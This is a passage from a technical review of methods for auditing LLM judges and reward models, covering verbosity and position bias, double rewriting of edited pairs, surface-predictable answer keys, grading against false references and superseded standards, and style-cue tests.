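Studies of verbosity bias usually depend on padding of this kind. Dev and colleagues ask a model to expand an answer with "additional explanation" and count any change in score as an error, but additional explanation can make an answer better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its length edit with a sentence on the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds details about jogging and cycling, 30 minutes a day, and lower cortisol levels. A judge may prefer it for its length or for the added information.

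Bharadwaj and colleagues partly address this by also asking people. Three raters compared the two versions in 100 pairs for each feature, and the study measures how far the models' preferences depart from the majority's. With this measure, the two versions don't have to be equally good, but the raters do need to be less swayed by length than the models, and we can't assume they are.

None of this disproves verbosity bias. Chen and colleagues used a criterion that is unusually sensitive to wording. Adding "as is well known" matters much less when judging whether a chat answer is helpful, so the share of faulty padding may be far lower there. But if researchers don't check their padding, they can't separate a preference for length from a reaction to changed content, and their estimate of the bias could be too high or too low.

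*BabelJudge* (2026) pads answers with repeated sentences. The longer answer contains nothing new and is therefore worse, so a judge that prefers it has made a mistake, whatever the reason. Preferring the shorter answer doesn't show that a judge ignores length, though, because the judge may penalise obvious repetition and still reward less obvious padding.

### Off-target changes and double rewriting

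A model told to change only one attribute of a text will often change others too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem in reward models, which score answers to guide the training of other models. In one example, a reward model gave −7.6 to a film review that began with a vowel and was full of typos. When GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. The two-point rise therefore can't be attributed to the first letter alone.

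Their remedy is to rewrite the text a second time and compare the two rewrites. GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that begins with a vowel. The typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6, so the estimated effect of the first letter was zero. For an original text y that has the attribute, the estimate is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)),

where R is the score and Re(y, w) is a rewrite of y that has the attribute if w is 1 and lacks it if w is 0. The score of the original does not appear at all. For texts that start without the attribute, the order of the rewrites is reversed, and the auditor averages over many texts.

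Reber and colleagues tested double rewriting on a feature that should have almost no effect on the score, whether a review begins with a vowel. They added typos to a growing share of the words in the reviews that did, and left the other reviews clean. As the typos increased, comparing originals with single rewrites made an opening vowel appear to lower the score more and more, while the effect estimated by double rewriting stayed near zero. On real reward models, double rewriting gave much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers. Some of the reported length bias may therefore come from other differences between long and short answers.

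The method provably gives the right average under two assumptions. The first is that the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions, as when GPT-4o corrects typos whatever else it is asked to do. This is doubtful for length. A phrase like "as is well known" would tend to appear when a model lengthens a text and disappear when it shortens one, so the two rewrites would still differ in it, and double rewriting would not have fixed the problem with the padded sentences.

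The second assumption is that an unwanted change adds the same amount to the score whether or not the attribute is present. Pass-or-fail verdicts are unlikely to satisfy this, because correcting a typo can turn a borderline fail into a pass but has no effect on an answer that would already pass. An auditor who uses the method should ask the judge for graded scores.

Some rewrites are nonsense. GPT-4o was asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, and it produced a question about clothes that are "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues found such cases by reading samples and avoided datasets in which the attribute often made no sense.

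Bharadwaj and colleagues later used double rewriting to build pairs for three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and for reward models. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a feature raises a reward model's score by adding it to the lower-scoring of two answers and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it. If rewriting only polished the prose, both scores would tend to rise and the feature would fail the second test. Of the features that GPT-4o proposed for one reward model, 46% passed the first test and 36% passed both.

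Flawed edits matter more when the effect being measured is small. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) use edited pairs to correct the combined scores of a panel of judges. They prove that their estimate of the panel's response to a cue is accurate only if the errors, including those from imperfect edits, are small compared with that response. If a cue flips half of all verdicts, the effect will show up even if some of the edits are sloppy, but an effect of two or three percentage points could come entirely from the edits.

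### Answer keys that surface features predict

Auditors who test a judge on a public benchmark rely on someone else's labels, which may be predictable without assessing the answers. Chen and colleagues tested this on five public benchmarks with three simple predictors. One used only the length of an answer, another used ten surface measurements such as counts of punctuation and hedging words, and the third used short strings of characters. Four of the benchmarks contain pairs of answers with a labelled winner, and on those the predictors picked the winner in 55% to 67% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

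RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, constrained its winning answers to be no longer than the losing ones because many models favour long answers. In the released set, the rule "pick the shorter answer" is right for 59.7% of pairs, so the length confound remains but now rewards a preference for short answers. RM-Bench did best of the four, at 54.7%. Its designers wrote the answers at three levels of style and crossed them, so that style alone is a poor guide to which answer should win.

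The highest figure, 67.4%, was for the human votes in MT-Bench. Voters may have preferred longer answers because they were better or because they liked length for its own sake, and Chen and colleagues could not tell which. Either way, a judge that agreed with two thirds of those votes would have done no better than a program that cannot assess answers, so its score would be no evidence that it had assessed them.

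The same check is worth running on pairs that an auditor has built. In the set by Chen and colleagues, 64% of the scope edits made the sentence longer, against 39% of the strength edits, so a judge that favored longer sentences would grade the two types differently regardless of what the sentences claimed. They compared the judges' grades with sentence length and found only a weak relation, in the opposite direction from their main result. If a surface predictor can pick out the edited sentence much more often than chance, the auditor should rebalance the pairs before giving them to any judge.

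## Tests that change the evidence

At matched invariance, the seven inexpensive judges that Chen and colleagues tested on scientific sentences changed an average of 5.5% of their verdicts after neutral edits (an invariance of 0.945) and about 32% after edits that made a claim go beyond its evidence (a sensitivity of 0.319). They missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered, and the real share may be higher because sensitivity counts any flip, including one in the wrong direction.

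| Edit | Type | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | Strength | 37.9% |
| Restate one observation as a general property | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier | Strength | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Strength | 21.0% |
| Reorder clauses | Neutral | 8.4% |
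| Make the wording more formal | Neutral | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | Neutral | 2.9% |

Sensitivity, the share of verdicts that changed after evidence edits, ranged from 9.3% for Llama 4 Scout to 56.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of these changes are noise, since Haiku gave a sentence the same grade on a second run only 41% of the time. But neutral edits changed only 8% of its verdicts, so noise can't explain most of the 56.1%. None of the seven judges was among the strongest models of 2026, and a stronger one might catch far more of the edits.

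### Why judges miss a removed hedge

Sensitivity averaged 0.383 for scope edits, which widen what a claim covers, and 0.262 for strength edits, which make it more certain. All seven judges were more sensitive to scope edits, although for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.003. Chen and colleagues had predicted an average gap of 0.33 and had said in advance that a gap below 0.10 would count as a refutation. The observed gap of 0.121 was slightly above that threshold, but its confidence interval, from 0.05 to 0.19, includes values below it.

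They had expected a gap because deleting a hedge or a condition leaves a fluent sentence with no sign that anything is missing. The figures for individual edits don't fit this explanation well. Judges noticed a deleted condition more often than a widened population, and they mostly missed added intensifiers, even though the added words are visible in the sentence. Deleted conditions may be easier to notice because they are long. The median deletion of a condition changed the sentence's length by 13%, compared with about 4% for edits to hedges and intensifiers. But strengthening a quantifier changed the length by only 3%, and it was one of the two edits that judges noticed most.

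The data fit somewhat better with a different grouping of the edits, which separates changes to explicit statements of scope from changes to words of degree and possibility, such as "markedly" or "may". Chen and colleagues thought of this grouping only after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new data. They also claim in their abstract that pressure to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite directions, but they did not run an experiment to test this.

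### Whether a coarse scale hides the change

A judge might detect that a claim has become stronger and still return the same verdict. Its scale may be too coarse to give the two sentences different grades, or the grade may fall without crossing the cut-off. Chen and colleagues accept this objection and note that they did not run a test with a finer scale.

A coarse scale could well have limited GLM-4.7 Flash's sensitivity. It gave at least seven distinct grades, but used most of them so rarely that only two cut-offs were usable. Coarseness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Haiku and DeepSeek V4 Flash each had nine usable cut-offs and still differed in sensitivity (0.561 and 0.245). Finer grades can also be less repeatable, as Haiku's were.

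A result from building the pairs counts more directly against the objection. The model that verified the edits saw both sentences side by side and was asked whether the second claimed more than the first, less, or the same. It detected 24.1% of 957 scope edits and 8.8% of 794 strength edits. Nobody had checked all of those edits by hand, and the verifying model was not one of the judges. Still, a model can miss most of these changes even when it doesn't have to give a score.

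### Grading against a false reference

Lee and colleagues changed the evidence by replacing the reference answer. One of their questions is how many campuses the University of California has. The original reference is 10, and a randomly chosen replacement is 126. The judge grades one answer that gives 10 and another that gives 126, each against both references. An answer should pass only if it matches the reference, so replacing the reference reverses the correct verdict on both answers.

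The table shows results for SciQ, a set of science questions, with randomly chosen replacements. A judge that followed the false reference would have 100% in the fourth column and 0% in the last.

| Judge | Accuracy with original reference | Accuracy with false reference | Passed false answers that matched it | Passed true answers that contradicted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
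| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |

A judge that failed every answer would score 50% with a false reference. GPT-4o came close to this, passing about 14% of the answers that matched the reference and about 14% of those that didn't. If it had ignored the reference and graded by what it had learned in training, it would have passed most of the true answers. It seems instead to have required an answer both to be true and to match the reference, which is impossible when the reference is false. Qwen-3-30B did much the same. Llama-3.3-70B relied more on what it had learned in training, and passed true answers that contradicted the reference almost twice as often as false answers that matched it.

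### Evidence that prior belief is the cause

The judges did worse when the reference was more obviously false. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell only to 77.1%. When Lee and colleagues replaced one person's name with another, famous names caused larger drops than obscure ones. Judges presumably have a strong prior that Dwayne Johnson did not star in *The Elephant Man*, but no strong priors about obscure people. The drops were also smaller for facts that change quickly, about which the judges' priors are probably weaker. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* proposes a similar hypothesis for safety judges, that added context affects their verdicts more when their priors are uncertain.

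Lee and colleagues also collected questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's answer as the replacement. Accuracy then barely dropped, and they conclude that judges can follow a replaced reference when they agree with it. This test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judges graded about equally well against the original reference, which contradicted their own answers. If any conflict with a belief caused errors, accuracy should have been lower with the original reference. Perhaps the judges held these particular beliefs weakly, or recognised the original answer as correct once they saw it.

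The researchers then read 50 cases in which asking GPT-4o to reason step by step had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the written reasoning appealed to outside knowledge. In one, the false reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the enemy should be Shere Khan, and that the answer matching the reference therefore failed. The researchers picked only cases in which reasoning had done harm, so the 50 are not a random sample.

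Together, the results are good evidence that firm beliefs interfere with grading, but they don't cleanly separate the effect of a judge's belief from the effect of a strange reference. A judge given "126" as the reference when it would have answered "10" may treat its input as faulty.

### Whether more capable judges do better

Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists as models become more capable, based on a comparison of model sizes. On SciQ with random replacements, accuracy fell more for larger models, by 42 points for Qwen-2.5-7B, 49 for the 32B version and 58 for the 72B version.

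The paper's own results for GPT-5 contradict the broader claim. GPT-5 lost 2.3 points on SciQ and at most 2.8 on any of the four datasets. The thinking version of Qwen-3-30B, which reasons at length before it answers, lost 13.8 points, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. Size did help among the thinking models, since the 4B thinking model lost 40 points. The conclusion holds for larger versions of models that answer directly, but not for capability in general.

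Prompting an older judge to reason is no substitute for using a newer reasoning model. Step-by-step reasoning increased GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random replacements and reduced it from 22.0 to 17.8 points with plausible ones. Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the supplied reference worked better against random replacements, but the drop was still 34.1 points. An auditor who finds this weakness should try a newer reasoning model before spending much time on the prompt.

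### Beliefs that the criterion makes irrelevant

A judge's beliefs can also distort its verdict when there is no reference to contradict them. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models rate the persuasiveness of arguments on subjective, harmful and misinformation topics. Their dataset of 27,756 arguments varies the position each one defends. Models scored bare assertions that agreed with their training above well-made arguments for the other side, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. In 88% of the failures, the model inflated a rating because the argument agreed with its beliefs. The researchers found the same problem when models judged essays and debates.

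Without that instruction, some of this would be defensible, because a false premise can make an argument less persuasive to an informed reader. If the criterion is rhetoric alone, the position is a cue and the quality of the argument is the evidence. An auditor can then build two kinds of test pair. In the first, two equally good arguments support opposite positions, and the judge should score them equally. The second pairs a good argument with a bad one for the same position, and the judge should score the good one higher. A judge that fails the first test but passes the second can assess rhetoric but also gives higher scores to positions it agrees with.

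### Checking whether a document is still in force

GPT-4o put too little weight on the reference in its prompt, but the judges in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* put too much weight on a record. The researchers used the official index of internet standards to find 48 cases where one document had replaced another. Each question asked which document specified a technology on a given date, and the judge had to check an answer that cited one document. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but the researchers had removed sentences that stated the replacement, so the judge had to infer it.

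They used four kinds of answer:

- A fault cites the old document for a date after its replacement, which is wrong.
- A control cites the new document for the same date, which is correct.
- A date control cites the old document for a date before the replacement existed, which is also correct. A judge that objects to every old document will wrongly reject it.
- A decoy cites an older document from a different pair, in which the newer document updated the older one without replacing it. The citation is correct, but a judge that objects whenever a newer document exists will reject it.

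In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults, but it also objected to 43 of the 48 date controls. The controls showed that it was objecting to old documents almost regardless of the date in the question.

A judge got credit for a fault only if it gave the right reason, that a newer document had replaced the cited one. In one condition of the pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citation and objected to all 24 faults, but it gave the right reason for only 11. Counting every objection would also have made the judges look worse on correct answers. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of the 48 correct answers used as controls, but it never gave an outdated document as the reason.

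Next, the researchers deleted half the entries in a record of replacements, then added a line from that record. For 24 of the faults, the line wrongly listed the old document as in force. The record remained correct about the 48 decoys. The table shows how many of those 24 faults each judge caught, with its false alarms on the decoys in brackets.

| Judge | Texts only | Record says "in force" | Record marked as unverified | Warning that record is incomplete |
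|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 (6) | 1 (0) | 18 (4) | 22 (6) |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 (8) | 9 (0) | 24 (10) | 23 (8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 (9) | 9 (4) | 17 (9) | 17 (7) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 (6) | 0 (0) | 2 (1) | 5 (1) |

When the authoritative record was added, every judge missed some faults it had caught without it, and none caught any new ones. The same happened when the researchers deleted a second random half of the entries, though the two halves overlapped. Which judge loses the most is less certain. In the pilot, which used a different set of deletions, Claude still caught 10 of the 11 faults it had caught from the texts.

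### Was it unreasonable to trust the record?

The prompt presented the line as a lookup in an amendment record and did not indicate that any entries were missing. With a correct record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, and false alarms on decoys fell to zero for every judge except Claude, which had four. A judge that treated the record as complete therefore had good reason to base its verdict on it.

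A record known to have gaps should carry much less weight. Suppose a judge is told that half of all replacements are missing from the record. The record would then list no replacement for any document still in force, and none for half of the out-of-date documents. The lack of a listed replacement would therefore favour "in force" by only two to one. If the judge had given a 90% probability, based on the texts, that a document was out of date, the odds should fall from 9:1 to 9:2, which is still a probability of about 82%.

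In one condition, the line read "no replacement recorded", which was true. Gemini caught 6 of the 24 faults, GPT-5.5 caught 10, Claude caught 11 and Gemma caught none. The judges treated the lack of an entry as strong evidence. That is a mistake unless the record is nearly complete, and nothing in the prompt indicated whether it was.

The judges' failure to mention the conflict is harder to justify. Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Gemma raised no objection to any of the faults they missed under the "in force" line, and Claude raised none to 13 of the 15 it missed. In two cases the newer document's title described the older one as now historic, and Gemini still missed both. The reply format may be partly responsible, since it had no option for reporting that the record and the texts disagreed. When the researchers added that option, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults, so it had apparently detected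 many of the conflicts. Gemma used it for 3, GPT-5.5 for 2 and Claude for none.

A judge can also write down conflicting evidence and then ignore it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had judges, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Small 4, list the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict, and allowed them to answer that the evidence was mixed. Some verdicts were one-sided even though the judge's own list had evidence on both sides. The list shows an auditor that the judge found the evidence but used it badly. However, asking for the list may change the judge's behaviour, so the result may not carry over to the ordinary prompt.

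### What the warnings cost

The "unverified" label and the warning each restored most or all of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, which recovered at most 5 of its 13. Claude's recovery was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, partly because it had lost only 8 catches.

False alarms on decoys also returned with the warning, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 raised exactly as many as they had with no record. An incomplete record still gives some evidence that a decoy is in force, so a judge that only gave the record less weight should have raised fewer false alarms than it did without the record. The researchers conclude that these judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts. That seems right, although each judge raised only six or eight false alarms, so a small benefit from the record could go unnoticed.

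A judge can rely on the texts without checking them. Gemma caught 29 of the 33 faults in which the two documents had nearly the same title, but only 2 of the 15 in which the titles differed. Every decoy that any judge flagged also had nearly identical titles. The judges may have taken a close resemblance between two documents as a sign that one replaced the other. That works well for internet standards but might work badly for contracts. Some of the false alarms are debatable, because a few decoys had a newer document that introduced a new version of the protocol, and a reader could reasonably prefer to cite that document.

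If a system's record is incomplete and outdated citations do more harm than unnecessary objections, the warning is worth adding for a judge that responds to it as GPT-5.5 does. For a judge like Gemma, completing the record would be better.

### Reversing the answer or the rubric

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge follows a rubric (a written list of criteria) when evaluating health conversations. For each conversation and criterion, Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict as intended in only 37.7% of 493 pairs.

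They also kept the answer fixed and had Mistral-7B reverse the criterion. The verdict then flipped for 16.8% of answers written by a Gemma model and 32.2% of those by a Llama model.

Both the judge and the model that wrote the pairs are small and old, so these figures are weak evidence about stronger judges. It is also unclear how many of the missing flips were judge errors. The researchers checked the pairs qualitatively, but they acknowledge that errors in the answers and ambiguous criteria may have contributed. If Mistral failed to write an answer that violated the criterion, the judge was right to keep its verdict.

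A criterion can have more than one opposite. The opposite of "advises seeing a doctor" could be "does not advise seeing a doctor" or "advises against seeing a doctor". An answer that never mentions doctors fails the original criterion, passes the first opposite and fails the second. A judge that returned "fail" under both the original and the second opposite would therefore be right both times. Auditors should have people determine the correct verdict for each answer under each criterion, rather than assume that reversing the criterion reverses the verdict.

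### Reasoning and the conclusion it reaches

A judge grading the quality of reasoning should mark down a solution with a broken step, even if the final answer is correct. Mittal and Arike broke one step in the middle of each maths solution and left the conclusion unchanged. In the first test, the judge saw only the steps up to the one in question.

| Judge | Flagged the broken step | Flagged the same step when it was sound |
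|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% |

DeepSeek found the most errors, but it also rejected almost three times as many sound steps as the other judges. The judges did much worse with whole solutions. They reported an error in 88% to 94% of the broken solutions but also in 40% to 55% of the intact ones, so much of their apparent skill at finding errors was a tendency to report errors even where there were none. They identified the faulty step in only 56% to 68% of the broken solutions.

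The judges were too lenient about missing steps. After Mittal and Arike removed 70% of the steps from the middle of the solutions, average completeness scores were still around 3 out of 4. A solution that reads smoothly and reaches the right conclusion may look complete to a judge that doesn't reconstruct the argument.

The reverse test keeps the reasoning and changes only the final answer. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes a good design for it ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning). Three judges that reason before answering (V4-Flash, Qwen3.6 and R1-distill) each assess several versions of the same 720 maths solutions. One version changes only the final answer to a wrong number, so the reasoning contradicts the answer. Another puts the same wrong number everywhere the correct value appeared, so the solution is consistent but wrong. If a judge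 passes the consistent version more often, it is rewarding agreement between the reasoning and the answer.

Other versions damage the reasoning and keep the correct answer, for example by deleting the last quarter of the steps. A judge that rejects these must have looked at the reasoning, but may not have followed the argument, because the deletion leaves a visible break. Replacing a single step, as Mittal and Arike did, avoids that problem. The version with only the final answer changed is also easy to reject without checking any mathematics, because a judge can compare the last step with the answer.

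Seeing the conclusion may also lead a judge to score the reasoning higher. *VERIFY* (2025), a benchmark of visual puzzles, compares judgments of reasoning with and without the final choice. It suggests that including the choice may make the reasoning seem more complete and the judges more favourable. One precaution is to remove the final answer before the judge sees the reasoning, as *Brittlebench* (2026) does. But its prompt still gives the judge the correct answer, and the last lines of the reasoning may well reveal the model's answer, so the judge could compare the two without assessing the argument.

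The reasoning also influences the verdict on the answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept an image, a question and an answer fixed and changed only the explanation. On average, ordinary plausible explanations shifted judgments about as much as explanations written to persuade.

It is reasonable for a judge to give some weight to the reasoning presented with an answer, because sound reasoning is evidence that the answer is right. But *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) points out that checking a chain of reasoning usually takes more ability than checking the answer, so a judge that can't tell whether the answer is correct probably can't tell whether the reasoning is sound either. Such a judge has little to rely on except how convincing the reasoning sounds.

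To find out how explanations influence a judge, an auditor can have it grade right and wrong answers, each with and without an explanation. If explanations raise the pass rates of both by similar amounts, the judge has mainly become more lenient, and a stricter cut-off may correct this. If they help wrong answers more than right ones, the judge has become worse at telling the two apart, and changing the cut-off won't restore that ability.

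## Tests that change position, labels and style

If a judge reverses its verdict when two answers are swapped, it may favour one position, it may rate the answers as nearly equal, or it might have given a different verdict on a second run even without the swap.

### Judging every pair in both orders

Shi, Ma and colleagues, in *Judging the Judges* (2025), used three measures that help to separate these causes. Repetition stability is how often the judge gives the same verdict when the identical prompt runs again. Position consistency is how often it picks the same answer after the two have changed places. Preference fairness, as *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) explains it, concerns how far the judge favours answers in a particular position. An auditor can get all three from one procedure:

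1. Run each pair in both orders, at least three times per order, with caching turned off so that the provider can't return a stored verdict.
2. Compare the runs within each order. Any differences are re-run noise.
3. Take the majority verdict for each order and count the pairs in which the same slot wins both times. These pairs have reversed.
4. Count how many of the reversed pairs went to the first slot and how many to the second.

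The last count matters because many reversals can coexist with a small overall pull. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs, must name a winner each time, and never changes its verdict on a re-run. In 80 pairs the same answer wins in both orders. The first slot wins twice in 12 pairs and the second slot wins twice in 8, so 20% of the pairs reverse. Yet the first slot wins only 80 + 24 = 104 of the 200 comparisons, or 52%. If F pairs go to the first slot twice and S pairs to the second, out of N, the first slot's share differs from one half by

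(F − S) / 2N,

which is 0.02 here. A leaderboard built from many such verdicts in random order would hardly suffer, but 20 of the 100 pairs would still have a winner that depended on the order.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports this overall pull for 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat answers with human votes. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. If Qwen gave no ties, it must have picked the same slot in both orders for at least 38% of its pairs. Noise can't explain that, because Qwen's agreement with itself across repeated runs was 0.992 out of 1. Norman and colleagues suggest that a highly repeatable judge should have a pull below 0.10. That limit is lenient, since a judge that can't give ties and has a pull of exactly 0.10 picks the same slot in both orders for at least 20% of its pairs, and a judge with a much lower pull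 may do so just as often.

### Why close pairs reverse

Suppose a judge favours answer X by a margin m and has a pull b toward whichever answer comes first. X wins in first place if m + b is positive, and in second place if m − b is positive, so the verdict reverses when the margin is smaller in size than the pull. Reversal rates from different datasets therefore aren't comparable, because a weak pull can reverse many verdicts when the answers are close in quality, and a strong pull may reverse few when one answer is plainly better.

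Shi and colleagues collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on 22 tasks, with answers from about 40 models. They found that chance could not explain the position effects, which varied a lot between judges and tasks. The effects depended strongly on the quality gap between the two answers and weakly on the length of the prompt. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, reports that verdicts become more consistent as the quality gap grows.

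A gap in quality between two answers makes reversals less likely only if the judge can detect it. Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, whose harder questions have objectively correct answers. The median judge reversed its verdict on 9% of pairs on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B went from 7.7% to 25.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed less often on JudgeBench, at 0.58 times their MT-Bench rates. These two judges picked the correct answer on about 96% of JudgeBench items, so they could presumably tell which answer was better.

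Typed decision models return a probability, which shows how close each verdict was. When Lukassen and colleagues pooled most of their tests of order, labels and style, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. The LLM judges of 2026 tended to flip on the same prompts as the typed models, which suggests that some cases are close for almost any judge.

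Position bias seems to vary between questions. If it were the same for every pair, all reversals would go to the same slot. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini preferred the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which is well within chance, but reports significant position effects on 24 of the 29 in separate tests of each question. An auditor who looked only at the total would have missed these effects.

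### Whether newer judges still follow the order

In the October 2026 tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the five judges from 2026 changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 when the answers were swapped in order than when the test was re-run. The two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, changed 37 and 21 more. All eight typed decision models had a position bias, changing up to 24 verdicts in 100, even though the prompt told them to ignore the order.

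A November 2026 study, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found far more reversals. Four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries and had to choose a winner. GPT-OSS-120b picked the same slot in both orders for 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 for up to 53%. A judge choosing at random would do so for 50%. Both models are older than the five 2026 judges in the October tests, and two summaries of the same text may be hard to rank, so the two studies don't contradict each other. But an auditor can't assume that position no longer matters without knowing the judge and the material.

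### Allowing ties

If the judge may declare a tie, judging a pair in both orders has four possible outcomes instead of two: the same answer wins twice, the same position wins twice, the judge declares a tie in one order only, or it declares a tie in both. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave three small judges 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same checklist of requirements, so the right verdict was a tie.

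| Judge | Same answer twice | Same slot twice | Tie in one order | Tie in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

Llama and the smaller Qwen model, Qwen2.5-14B, named a winner in almost every comparison, so their overall rates of false preference were nearly identical. Llama almost always chose by position, while Qwen picked the same text in both orders for 27 pairs, perhaps because of the text's style or a difference that the checklist missed. Averaging over both orders would cancel out Llama's preference for a position but not Qwen's preference for a particular text.

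*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* defines overall order consistency as the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders or the judge declares a tie in both. A judge that always answers "tie" would get a perfect score, so an auditor should report consistent wins and consistent ties separately.

### Two identical answers

Putting the same answer in both slots tests whether a judge favors one for reasons other than its content. Usami and colleagues call a preference between identical answers "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in the dark. The test needs no human labels because identical answers are equally good.

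Most judges now pass the test of comparing two identical answers. On 102 questions, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B never preferred one copy to the other, and gpt-oss-120b did so twice under one of two prompts. Zero out of 102 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 2.9%, at the 95% level Usami and colleagues used. Pairs of empty answers should be counted separately. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical texts but named a winner on all 80 pairs of blank ones. Pooling the two groups would have suggested a bias on two thirds of all inputs, but the fault was in how the system handled missing answers.

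Passing this test is weak evidence that a judge ignores order. The same Llama model that called every pair of identical texts a tie chose by position on 58 of the 60 pairs of different but equally good texts. A judge can recognize two copies of a text without assessing either, in which case its bias toward one position has no effect.

Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), which is unrelated to the study by Shi and colleagues with the same main title, found almost no position bias in five judges, at most 0.04, and called it negligible. But Soumik measured this using identical answers. Norman and colleagues tested one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on ordinary pairs and measured a pull of 0.125, among the largest in their audit.

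Answers that differ in wording but are provably equal make a harder test. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 pairs of short programs, checked exhaustively that both programs in each pair gave the same output on every allowed input, and added a faulty version of each program. Three judges, including gpt-oss-120b, declared a tie on all 96 pairs in both orders. The faulty versions are there to catch a judge that always answers "tie", and gpt-oss-120b picked the correct program over the faulty one every time.

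### Adding a style cue to each answer in turn

To test whether length, tone, formatting or citations sway a judge, the auditor adds the cue to one answer and checks whether the verdict changes. In March 2026, Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind, JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases. Seven concern an answer's style: length, citations, attractive formatting, assertive wording such as "undoubtedly", flattery, emotional tone and needless detail. To test for another, the benchmark inserts "wait, let me think about it" between the two answers, which may lead the judge to treat the second as a correction of the first. The remaining four are claimed majorities, position, gender and race.

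The pairs of answers come from a dataset of human preferences. One model adds the cue, and a second, strong model discards any pair where the cue changed which answer is better. Zhou and colleagues then count only cases the judge got right without the cue, so that mistakes it already made aren't counted as bias. They tested 18 judges, 11 that write out verdicts and 7 that return only a score, and found significant biases that varied from judge to judge.

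A noisy judge gets some answers right by luck and will lose some of them on any second run, even without a cue. An auditor who counts only initially correct verdicts therefore still has to subtract the re-run rate. This method also can't detect a cue that pushes a judge from the wrong answer to the right one.

The result depends on which answer carries the cue, as the test with invented citations showed. Ye and colleagues mostly added padding and citations to the worse answer, so a judge that dislikes padding would look robust. Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better answer and found that all five of the 2026 LLM judges were biased against padding. GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded it. The same two-sided design works for labels, such as an author's name, but the auditor also needs a neutral label as a control. When Lukassen and colleagues added notes about an assistant's identity, typed decision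 models changed no more verdicts than with the note "software engineer".

Emotional tone had the largest effect in those tests. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered a typical typed model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some of the changed verdicts may have been justified, because both answers in each pair were correct and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. An angry rewrite may well make an answer less clear. Some rewrites changed almost every LLM judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which fits that explanation, but Lukassen and colleagues note that only human ratings of the rewrites could settle the question.

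### Formatting

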